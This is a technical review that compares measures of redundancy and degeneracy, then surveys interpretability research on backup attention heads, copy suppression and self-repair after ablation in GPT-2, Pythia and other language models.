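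With a perfect backup, perturbing one part has no effect because the other keeps the output at 1, so MI^P is zero for each part alone. If both are perturbed, the output fails a quarter of the time, and MI^P is 0.81 bits. Without a backup, the parts behave like the two series switches that rest closed, and MI^P is 1 bit for each part alone and 0.81 bits for both together. The D_N of a two-part system is the average MI^P of the single parts minus half the MI^P of both together.

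| | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| One part perturbed | 0 | 1 |
| Both parts perturbed | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| R | −0.81 | 1.19 |
| D_N | −0.41 | 0.59 |
| Output after one part is lost | Works | Fails |

Both measures are negative for the system with a perfect backup and positive for the system without one. The result is the same if the second part is a standby that is off until the first part fails. Perturbing the first part still has no effect on the output, because the standby starts whenever it is needed. Perturbing the standby also has no effect while the first part is running.

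The signs change if the parts rest at 0. In the system with a backup, each part then controls the output completely when the other is off, so R is 1.19 and D_N is 0.59. When both parts are needed, R is −0.81, as it is for the series switches that rest open, and D_N is −0.41. So the choice of resting state determines whether a backup raises or lowers the score.

If we average over both resting states to avoid the problem, each part alone carries half a bit in either system, and both systems have an R of 0.19 and a D_N of 0.09, so the measures can no longer tell them apart. Exchanging the labels "working" and "not working" for the parts and the output turns the system in which either part is enough into the one in which both are needed. Mutual information does not change when labels are exchanged, so it does not depend on which state is the failure. But protection against loss means that a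 particular output survives when a part goes from working to not working.

A system whose parts add their contributions can also have a high R without being protected against the loss of a part. The four copies in one shared channel had an R of 8.99 bits, the highest of the three systems compared earlier. But if each copy normally supplies a quarter of the total the system needs, losing one reduces the output by a quarter. The mutual information hardly changes because it depends on how much the output can vary, not on its level.

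R and D_N therefore measure shared influence on an output, not protection against the loss of a part. The two often occur together, since parts that can each control an output may also be able to replace one another. They do not occur together when one part masks the effect of another, as a good backup does. Such masking may also explain some of the negative values Kocaoglu and Alexander found, because Boolean networks contain many rules in which one input can make another irrelevant.

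### Alternative measures and what they require

*Quantification of degeneracy in biological systems for characterization of functional interactions* (Li, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2012) adapted D_N to systems of differential equations, the usual way to model chemical reactions in cells. A companion paper, *Systematic Measures of Biological Networks, Part II* (Li and Yi, 2016), gives the full definition. The method adds a little noise to every variable at once and lets the system settle into a stable pattern of fluctuation. It then picks some variables as the output, divides the others into two groups, and computes how much the groups' information about the output overlaps, as in the 1999 formula. Negative overlaps count as zero. The system's degeneracy is the highest score that any choice of output gives, in the limit of very weak noise.

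This version requires an equation for every variable and a system that settles down. The search over outputs is also large, because each variable can belong to the output or to either of the two groups, so 10 variables allow up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 arrangements. The score comes from the output that maximises it, which may not be the function an investigator cares about.

Setting negative overlaps to zero stops synergy from cancelling overlap elsewhere in the system. Perturbing everything at once has a larger effect on the result. If S and T are the two groups, the overlap can be written as

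I(S;T) − I(S;T given O)

where the second term is the information that the groups share once the output is known. It cannot be negative, so the overlap is never more than I(S;T). Li and Yi use the average of I(S;T) as their measure of complexity and prove that high degeneracy always brings high complexity. Under the 1999 procedure this is not guaranteed: the four elements at different angles had a D_N of 5.34 bits and a complexity of zero. In the differential version, those independent elements would score zero for the same output.

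Li and colleagues applied their measure to a model of a cell with two receptors whose signals lead to the same response. Crosstalk between the two pathways produced high degeneracy, but redundant components did not. This agrees with the upper limit on the overlap, since crosstalk makes the pathways depend on each other. The score therefore partly reflects how the pathways interact, as well as whether either could do the other's job.

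The topological redundancy of Albert and colleagues requires only a diagram of which element affects which, and whether each effect is positive or negative. It doesn't require noise or equations. The method removes as many connections as possible while preserving every influence of one element on another, direct or indirect, and its sign. Topological redundancy is 1 − E′/E, where E is the original number of connections and E′ is the number left. Suppose A activates B, B activates C, and A also activates C directly. The method can remove the direct connection because A still activates C through B, so the redundancy is 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33.

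Finding the smallest possible E′ is computationally hard, but an approximate method usually comes within 10% of the minimum. Albert and colleagues could apply this method to networks with thousands of nodes. They found that signalling networks were more redundant than gene regulatory networks, and that social networks were more redundant than biological ones. Unlike R, the method identifies which connections are superfluous.

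Topological redundancy detects alternative routes between the same two points, which need not be alternative parts for the same job. Four switches wired directly to one lamp have a topological redundancy of zero, because removing any connection would cut off a switch. The method also ignores strength, so an indirect route counts as a replacement even if its effect is negligible. *Node-independent elementary signaling modes* (2016) proposes a redundancy measure for Boolean signalling networks that addresses a related weakness by considering functional dependencies between components as well as whether several paths exist.

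Sajid and colleagues (2020) define both terms within active inference, a theory that explains perception and action through an internal model of the world. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025) summarises their definitions. Degeneracy is the entropy of the beliefs an agent holds after an observation, so it is high when many explanations fit. Redundancy is the complexity cost of forming those beliefs, measured by how far they have moved from the agent's prior beliefs.

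If an agent begins with four equally likely explanations and an observation rules out two, the remaining uncertainty, 1 bit, is the degeneracy, and the size of the change in belief, also 1 bit, is the redundancy. If the observation rules out three, degeneracy is zero and redundancy is 2 bits. An efficient agent keeps redundancy low, so the word here means waste rather than spare parts. To use these definitions, an investigator needs a model of the agent's beliefs and must decide which physical parts, if any, correspond to the different explanations.

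Bi and colleagues define redundancy as how far a set of variables is from statistical independence. Total correlation is one such measure. Redundancy in this sense can be calculated from recorded activity alone, but because the definition doesn't include an output, two variables can be highly redundant even when neither contributes to the function in question.

Dey and Marchetti count the different elements that can perform one function, and they also propose several other scores for communication networks. The functional substitution score is the fraction of pairs whose structures differ by more than the threshold δ, among all pairs of elements that can perform the function. For the three radio links A, B and C described earlier, a threshold of 0.3 gives a score of 2/3. The algorithmic resilience quotient applies the same idea to algorithms, but counts a pair only if the two algorithms also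 perform almost equally well. Other scores cover alternative paths through a network and the layers of a communication system.

All these scores need a measure of structural difference and at least one threshold. Taking fractions also means that adding a spare part can lower the score. Two different links that can carry the same message score 1. Adding an identical copy of one lowers the score to 2/3, even though the network can now survive the loss of any two links instead of one.

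The two-part system shows how the results of these measures differ for a backup. The values below are again this report's own. For the differential version, both parts vary at random. For active inference, an observer starts by considering all four combinations of the parts equally likely, then sees that the output is working and infers which combinations are still possible.

| Measure | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
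|---|---|---|
| D_N, parts resting at 1 | −0.41 | 0.59 |
| D_N, parts resting at 0 | 0.59 | −0.41 |
| Li and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| Albert and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| Sajid and colleagues (degeneracy) | 1.58 | 0 |
| Dey and Marchetti (number of pairs, if the parts differ enough) | 1 | 0 |

Sajid and colleagues' definition gives the system with a backup a higher score because it starts from a working output and measures how many combinations of parts could produce it. Three combinations can if either part is enough, but only one can if both are needed. In two of those three, however, only one part is working, so it has no backup. Dey and Marchetti's count is also higher for the right system, but it requires a list of which elements can perform the function by themselves. Without that list, an investigator must disable one part and see whether the output survives.

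## Backup heads in the indirect object identification circuit

The idea of a backup head comes from Wang and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". John, the subject, appears twice and Mary once, so a simple rule gives the answer: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other.

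Wang and colleagues traced this rule to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they call a circuit. They worked backwards from the logits, looking at each step for the heads that most influenced those they had already found. They then mean-ablated everything outside the circuit except the MLP layers. The model still reached 87% of its original score, measured as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

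The first number in a head's name is its layer and the second is its position in that layer, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copy to mark "John" as repeated |
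| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup heads | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11, listed in the next table | Contribute little until the name movers are gone |

The S-inhibition heads carry two signals to the end of the sentence, one for where the first "John" stood and one for which name it was. Wang and colleagues tested the signals by replacing these heads' output with their output on altered sentences. The resulting scores roughly fit

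score ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it indicates Mary's position instead. The name signal t is 1 if correct, 0 if it carries an unrelated name and −1 if it carries "Mary". With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured score was −3.16. The model then favoured "John" almost as strongly as it normally favours "Mary".

### The heads that write the answer

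To find the heads that affect the logits directly, Wang and colleagues used a method they call path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the head's direct route to the logits, and held the other heads fixed. The score fell sharply when they did this for head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0, and rose for 10.7 and 11.10.

The first three are the name movers. On average they give "Mary" 0.59 of their attention, and the more attention they give a name, the more they raise its logit. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name, and counted how often that name was among the five tokens it raised most. The rate was above 95% for each name mover and below 20% for an average head. With the sign reversed, the same test gave 98% for the negative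 heads and 12% for an average head.

Several heads often do the same job in the circuit, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any others. The score fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching, the negative heads pushed against "Mary" less than before, and head 10.7 pushed slightly towards it. Several heads that had made small positive contributions now contributed the most. Wang and colleagues kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

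The eight backup heads do not all behave the same way. The table shows how each one behaves in the intact model and how much performance drops when it is removed after the name movers have been removed.

| Backup head | Behaviour in the intact model | Fall in score when removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.23 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.23 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.12 |
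| 9.0 | Like a name mover | 0.04 |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | 0.16 |
| 11.9 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | 0.04 |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and copies it | 0.42 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and copies it | 0.14 |

Wang and colleagues measured these drops in score with the 26-head circuit running alone. Without the name movers, the circuit scored 2.11. They then removed heads 10.10, 10.6, 10.2, 10.1, 11.2 and 9.7 in that order, without restoring any of them, and the score fell to 0.81. They tested heads 9.0 and 11.9 with the negative heads also removed, so those two drops are not strictly comparable with the rest.

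Heads 11.2 and 9.7 copy the wrong name, yet removing them lowered the score. Head 11.2 may behave differently once the name movers are removed, but head 9.7 cannot. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and layer 10 runs after layer 9, so removing the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) cannot change the output of 9.0 or 9.7. At most six of the eight backup heads can therefore change their output in response. If the measured influence of 9.0 or 9.7 rises, either a later component responds differently to the same output or LayerNorm magnifies it.

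### Contributions before and after the ablation

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the direct effects of all the heads before and after setting the name movers' output to zero. The row for other sources shows what remains of the score after subtracting the heads' direct effects.

| Source of the score | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
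| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Other sources, such as MLP layers | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Score | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The score fell by 11% in Gong and colleagues' study, compared with 5% in the original study by Wang and colleagues. The two percentages need not match, because Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and 15 sentence templates, while Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and mainly one template.

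The backups' combined contribution roughly tripled, from an average of 0.07 per head to 0.21. The contribution of head 10.6, which Gong and colleagues examine as an example, rose by the same amount. In the intact model, the backups together already supplied about a fifth of the score.

More surprisingly, the backups account for slightly less than half of the compensation among heads. The 133 other heads account for the rest. They include the two negative heads, which helped by suppressing "Mary" less.

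Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups' response affects the final score. With the name movers ablated, they fixed the outputs of the eight backups at their values from the intact model. The score fell by a further 0.57, so the response does support the score. This loss was only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added directly, which suggests that other components compensated for part of it.

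### Copy suppression

The negative heads' part in the repair is easier to explain. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what head 10.7 does across ordinary text. Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". The process has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, in this case "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that word.
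3. It lowers the word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war" and other continuations.

The weights of head 10.7 support this description. McDougall and colleagues calculated the head's output when it attends to a single token. For 85% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. When they gave the head a query that represented a strong prediction of one token, it attended most to that token in 96% of cases. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions in a large sample of web text.

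In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", a word that has already appeared, so the negative heads suppress it. Removing the name movers weakens that prediction, so the negative heads attend less to "Mary" and lower its logit less. This restores part of the score, although neither negative head has taken over copying the name.

McDougall and colleagues calculated that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. They measured each head's repair as its contribution to the score after the ablation minus its contribution before, then divided it by the total for all later heads. A head that lowers the score by 2 before the ablation and by 1 afterwards therefore contributes 1 unit of repair.

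The negative heads can also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 suppresses a word, the prediction that reaches head 11.10 is weaker, so 11.10 suppresses it less. Ablating 10.7 leaves the prediction in place, so 11.10 suppresses it more.

*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) suggests that the negative heads matter at least as much as the backups. It ablated name movers, backups and negative heads in 240 combinations, using 256 pairs of names. It reproduced the backup effect, but it ranked the interaction between the name movers and the negative heads first. All the sentences followed one template, so the ranking might differ for other wordings.

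### What switches a backup on

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier token and gives the most weight to the best matches. The name movers write into the residual stream at the last position, and later heads compute their queries from that stream, so the name movers can change where those heads attend.

McDougall and colleagues calculated this influence from the weights and found that it acts on the two groups in opposite ways.

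| | While the name movers copy "Mary" | Once they are ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | Attend more to "Mary" and lower its logit | Attend less and lower it less |
| Backup heads | Attend less to "Mary" and raise its logit slightly | Attend more and raise it more |

The name movers' normal output suppresses a backup head's attention, and removing that output ends the suppression, so the backup doesn't need a signal that something has failed.

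The release is also gradual. When Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers' output down by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the size of the backups' output rose almost in proportion, by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%, while randomly chosen heads hardly changed. The backups' combined contribution to the score tripled even though their output grew by only 15%, so most of the increase must come from a change in the content of their output. This is consistent with their attention shifting towards "Mary".

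It is less clear which part of the name movers' output limits the backups' contributions. McDougall and colleagues removed the part that raises the logit of "Mary", which copy suppression would depend on, and let the later heads compute their queries from what was left. Most backups' contributions hardly changed, so the important information must lie elsewhere in the output. McDougall and colleagues do not know what it represents. Even for the negative heads, the prediction of "Mary" explained only part of the effect.

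LayerNorm's rescaling could produce a similar pattern. Gong and colleagues tested this by holding LayerNorm's scaling factors at their original values. About 80% of the growth in the backups' importance remained, so rescaling can explain only a small part of it.

### Finding backups in an intact model

A perfect backup has no effect on the output while the main component works, as in the two-part system described earlier. Gong and colleagues prove that if researchers know only each head's activity and the effects of ablating it or changing it slightly, they sometimes cannot distinguish such a backup from a component with no connection to the output.

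Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and rank the heads by how much larger the effect is when the name movers are absent. They score a ranking by how often it places one of the eight known backup heads above a head that isn't a known backup. Guessing would score 50%. Their method scored 94%, compared with 60% for ablating heads one at a time in the intact model and 67% for the best of the standard attribution methods they tried, which estimate each head's importance in the intact model.

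However, two other measurements of the intact model did about as well as the new method. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers scored 93%, and ranking them by their attention to "Mary" scored 96%. The intact model therefore provides some evidence of which heads are the real backups. But these two rankings rely on a head's resemblance to the name movers and do not show whether it takes over when they fail.

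This growth depends on which heads are missing, and general damage does not produce it. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that disturbed the model about as much as the name movers did when removed. When they removed the 16 closest matches instead of the name movers, the known backups ranked highest only about 40% of the time.

The known backups are also an imperfect standard. Only four of them were among the eight heads with the most growth, and six were among the top 20. Some of this mismatch may come from the original list, which depended on a 2% threshold. Without ablating anything, Gong and colleagues made a second list of heads that attend to "Mary" and can copy names but contribute little in the intact model. It contained three of the original backups and two new heads, 11.1 and 11.6. When they then ablated the name movers, the heads on the new list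 responded more strongly than similar heads from the same layers.

Standard methods for mapping circuits can miss alternatives of this kind. Chen and colleagues (2025), cited by Gong and colleagues, showed that these methods can omit paths joined like an OR gate, where either path is enough to produce the output.

### Does dropout produce backups?

Dropout is a training method that sets randomly chosen values inside a network to zero at each step, so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout had made GPT-2 robust to missing parts and so produced the backup heads. This is plausible because one common form of dropout zeroes individual attention weights, which would sometimes cut a name mover's link to "Mary" during training. Another head that copied the name when this happened would reduce the model's error.

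The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without dropout and look for backup name movers in each. Neither McDougall and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues did this, but both studies include Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia models, though it was weaker than in GPT-2. Dropout may not be the reason for the difference, because GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, while Pythia uses two separate matrices. One explanation McDougall and colleagues consider for negative heads is that these heads correct a tendency to repeat the current token, which sharing a matrix can cause.

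Compensation in general does not require dropout either. Rushing and Nanda found that later components partly repair the loss of single heads in Pythia-1B on ordinary text. They measured self-repair of any kind, so their result does not show that Pythia has backup heads. Gong and colleagues tested for backup more directly, using induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. They removed the main induction heads from eight models in six families, including Pythia, and looked for heads whose importance grew. In all eight models, adding these heads to a partial circuit made its response to the removal more like the full model's than adding random heads did.

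Copy suppression and self-repair therefore don't require dropout, and heads that become more important after other parts are removed probably don't either. But the comparison with Pythia doesn't rule out that dropout makes backups more common or more effective.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that training is unlikely to favour two perfectly redundant parts, but that parts with different jobs may look redundant when studied on a selection of text as narrow as the IOI sentences. When they ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the name movers and backups helped predict the next token there too, while the negative heads worked against it. These heads evidently have uses beyond finding the indirect object, so training could have produced them without any pressure to protect this one task.

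### Other tasks, larger models and gaps in the circuit

The induction test is the broadest evidence that something like the backup effect occurs outside GPT-2. The models included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which are dozens of times larger than GPT-2 small but far smaller than the leading commercial systems. However, random heads are an easy comparison to beat. Gong and colleagues also tried adding each model's next strongest induction heads, and the heads whose importance had grown most did better than these in only five of the eight models.

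Gong and colleagues also removed groups of heads other than the name movers from GPT-2 small. They removed the S-inhibition, induction and duplicate token heads in turn and measured how much each remaining head contributed to the repair. Growth in importance agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12, so for these groups growth is a weak guide to which heads do the repairing.

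There is less evidence from GPT-2 medium. Wang and colleagues found that, as in the small model, few heads affect the logits directly, but some of these attend to neither name. McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in two of the three heads that most opposed the right answer.

When Wang and colleagues first described the circuit, they reported that it was incomplete. A complete circuit would score about the same as the full model after the same heads were removed from both. The scores were similar when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest mismatch, the two scores differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's normal score. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and they could not explain why these sets mattered.

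The simple rule about repeated names is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, so both names appeared twice before the final blank. A model that discarded every repeated name would have had no names left to choose from. GPT-2's score fell from 3.55 to 1.23, but the model still gave "Mary" the higher logit in 77% of cases.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, a 2025 case study of the same circuit, still defines backup heads as heads that perform the name movers' mechanism when the name movers are ablated. The later measurements support a looser definition. Most of these heads already do a little of the name movers' work in the intact model, and those in later layers do more of it as the name movers' output weakens. Others were already writing the same output before the ablation, and about half of the recovery comes from heads not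 listed as backups.

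## Self-repair without a dedicated backup

Language models also recover from ablations on other tasks and on ordinary text, often without an identifiable backup head. After a researcher removes one part of a model, many later components may each change their output a little and together make up for some of the loss, although none of them replaces the missing part.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters, built and trained like DeepMind's Chinchilla and without any dropout. They gave it 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one that names the baseball player Honus Wagner and stops just before the sport he played. For each statement, they followed these steps:

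1. Find the token that the intact model rates most likely, and record each layer's direct effect on its logit.
2. Replace the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on a different statement.
3. Let the later layers recompute, and record the direct effects again.
4. Repeat with other replacement statements, 15 in all, and average the results.

In the examples McGrath and colleagues examined closely, one later attention layer contributed much more after the ablation. When they removed attention layer 18, for example, layer 20's contribution grew, while those of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They admit that the name overstates the effect, since the replacement usually makes up for only part of what was lost.

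In the intact model, many late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely token. After the ablation, they lowered it less, which made up for part of the drop in that logit without any layer taking over the ablated component's function.

At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a layer that contributes 2 units would lower the logit by only about 0.6. Later attention layers do more of the repair when the missing layer is early, but by layer 23 almost all of it comes from the MLP layers. Only some cases of self-repair therefore involve one attention layer replacing another.

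The response was also most regular at layer 23, where the size of the direct effect that McGrath and colleagues removed explained 92% of the variation in the compensation. This figure measures how predictable the repair is rather than how complete it is, so a model that always restored exactly half of the loss would score 100%.

The method can only detect the repair of direct effects. Early attention layers contribute almost nothing directly to the logits, so there is little to measure in those layers. A layer whose contribution grows might also restore information that later layers need, but testing this would require removing several layers at once.

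### Single heads on ordinary text

An entire attention layer is a large part to remove, and factual statements are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation to remove one attention head at a time from models including GPT-2 small and medium, several Pythia models and Llama 7B. They ran the smaller models on a million tokens of general text. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most, because a typical head matters for few tokens.

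In every model, later components on average partly repaired the loss of many heads, especially heads in the later layers. The amount of repair varied widely between tokens. For the same head in Pythia-410M, it was negligible on some tokens and larger than the head's original contribution on others. When the repair was larger than the contribution, removing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit.

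For some heads, the size of the contribution had almost no relation to the change in the logit after ablation. Head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, for example, contributed substantially to some tokens, but the logit change showed no clear relation to the size of that contribution. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair, and identified two that contribute to it.

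### LayerNorm rescaling

The first mechanism is rescaling by LayerNorm, which requires no change in any head or MLP layer. LayerNorm divides the final residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length, so if an ablation shortens the stream, LayerNorm magnifies the remaining contributions.

How much the stream shortens depends on the direction of the head's missing output. Suppose the stream has length 50 and the head's output has length 1. If both point the same way, ablation leaves a length of 49, and LayerNorm magnifies what remains by 50/49, or about 1.02. If the output is at right angles to the rest of the stream, the length falls only to 49.99 and the magnification is negligible. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a head with a large direct effect is closer to the first case, because other components are probably promoting the same token.

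For a head with no later components except LayerNorm, they derive

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where S′ is the divisor after the ablation, "logit" is the token's original logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. The first term is the gain from magnifying the original logit. The second is the loss of the head's contribution, which LayerNorm also magnifies. If the logit is 10 and S/S′ is 1.02, the gain is 0.2.

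| Head's direct effect | Change without rescaling | Change with rescaling | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −1.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.10 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the logit rises after the ablation, so rescaling alone can produce the overshoot that Rushing and Nanda saw on some tokens. LayerNorm magnifies all the logits, so the gaps between them grow too, and a lead of 10 over another token grows by the same 0.2.

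In Pythia models, each attention layer runs in parallel with the MLP layer of the same number, so only LayerNorm follows a head in the last layer. Any repair of that head must therefore come from LayerNorm's rescaling. Among the tokens to which head 11.2 in Pythia-160M contributed most, LayerNorm's divisor decreased on 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

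Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across several models, rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. On many tokens, rescaling had a larger effect than the head's direct effect, so they capped values at 100% and counted negative values as zero. The 30% average could therefore mean that rescaling restores 30% on every token, or that it restores everything on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. They also sometimes describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restored 60% of a head's direct effect in total, including 30% from rescaling, then rescaling would account for half of the self-repair.

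Later studies found a smaller role for LayerNorm. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) worked with the larger GPT-2 XL and removed the ten heads that contributed most to the right name in the indirect object task. The model restored 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and changes in all other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for LayerNorm. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling.

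Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of score. Both later studies scored the difference between the logits of two answers, while Rushing and Nanda used the logit of one token. Multiplying by 1.02 adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but only 0.08 to a difference of 4.

### Neurons that stop erasing a prediction

The second mechanism explains how the late MLP layers respond. Each of the thousands of neurons in an MLP layer computes a number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the stream. Some neurons lower a token's logit after earlier components have raised it. Rushing and Nanda call this "erasure", and they call its disappearance after an ablation "anti-erasure".

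In one example, a later component cancels 0.7 of every unit that an earlier one adds to a logit. Removing the earlier component then lowers the logit by 0.3 units instead of 1, and the other 0.7 counts as self-repair.

To find such neurons, Rushing and Nanda removed head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the final MLP layer. They picked the tokens where that layer compensated most for the missing head, and for each token they picked the neuron that contributed most to the repair. Most of these neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit, and they lowered it less once the head was removed. The layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so measuring only the layer's total effect would have hidden the fact that these neurons lowered it.

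A few neurons can have a large effect. In Llama 7B, the final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, and the most helpful one restored at least 10% of a particular head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. However, which neurons help varies from one text to another. No neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens where head 10.11 of Pythia-160M received the most repair.

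These few neurons don't account for the whole response. About 60% of the neurons in the final layer hardly changed, while many of the other 40% changed slightly, in both directions, and these changes partly cancelled out. The contributions of the most helpful neurons can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair. No fixed group of neurons backs up a head in the way that the backup heads partly back up the name movers.

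### Opposition in the intact model

Ahmad and colleagues argue that anti-erasure is the general rule. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each judge simple factual statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They then changed the core's activation in steps and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and similar small units contributed to the right verdict.

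Their scale for the core's activation, λ, has three fixed points. It is 1 at the normal value, −1 at the value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between, where the core no longer favours either answer. A standby should contribute nothing until the core's signal has weakened enough, and then rise. What they found was closer to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is the unit's contribution to the right verdict, "own" is the part that does not depend on the core's signal, and γ is the effect of that signal. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, E is −1 in the intact model, which means the unit makes the right verdict less likely. E rises to 0.5 when the core is neutral and to 2 when the core's signal is reversed.

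The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units, and negative for 52 of them. Ahmad and colleagues call the units with a negative slope counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of a unit's range. Units whose weights were more closely aligned with the core's output tended to have a larger γ in absolute value, so the weights give some indication of which units will compensate.

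The proportions may not hold for other units, since Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They also acknowledge that other smooth curves could fit the same points. But Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they weakened the name movers. The backups' output grew almost in proportion to the weakening, without a visible threshold.

A response that follows a straight line can still include more than the release of opposition. In the numerical example, the unit's contribution rises by 1.5, from −1 to 0.5, when the core becomes neutral. The rise from −1 to 0 is the end of its opposition, but the last 0.5 is positive support for the verdict, which must come from a source other than the core. A component can therefore be a counterweight in the intact model and still replace part of what an ablation removes.

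### Less repair in larger models

If much of self-repair comes from reduced opposition, a model with less opposition to begin with should recover less. Gupta and colleagues found this pattern in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On the indirect object task, they removed enough name-copying heads from each model to take away 0.5 logits of direct effect. The smallest model recovered about 0.55 logits, while the largest recovered about 0.12. Copy-suppression heads normally subtracted 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest.

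In a separate test, the researchers held selected heads at their normal outputs after the ablation to keep them from responding. They chose the heads that had accounted for 90% of the positive response on another set of sentences.

| Logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Fall in score when everything can respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Fall when the selected heads cannot respond | 0.08 | 0.88 |
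| Fall when copy-suppression heads cannot respond either | 0.73 | 1.02 |

The negative value means the smallest model scored slightly better after the ablation. In the largest model, blocking the selected heads' response lowered the score by another 0.30 logits, so their response was still protecting the score. But the attention heads' direct effects rose by only 0.07 in total. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful changes may partly cancel out when many heads respond, though they have not tested this. Covering 90% of the positive response took 34 heads in the largest model, compared with one in the model with 1 billion parameters. By this measure, only the smaller of these two models has something like a dedicated backup.

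### Iterative inference

Erasure and rescaling describe how a loss shrinks, but not why later layers would do an earlier layer's usual work. Rushing and Nanda consider a possible explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, which treats the residual stream as a running guess at the next token and each layer as a step that reduces its error. If one step is missing, more error remains, and a later layer that can correct it will do so.

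If the name movers work this way, some earlier component writes a signal that a name needs copying, and several heads can respond to it. The first to respond copies the name and also writes a signal to later heads that the name has been copied. Without that first head, the original signal is still in the stream when a later head reads it.

Some of the evidence comes from applying the final LayerNorm and unembedding to the residual stream after an intermediate layer. The right token often already has a high logit there, and later layers tend to raise it. Rushing and Nanda also fed heads' own outputs back into their inputs. Head 21.1 of GPT-2 medium contributed less as they increased the amount, which the hypothesis predicts for a head that detects when its job is done. Other heads contributed more, which fits the hypothesis less well.

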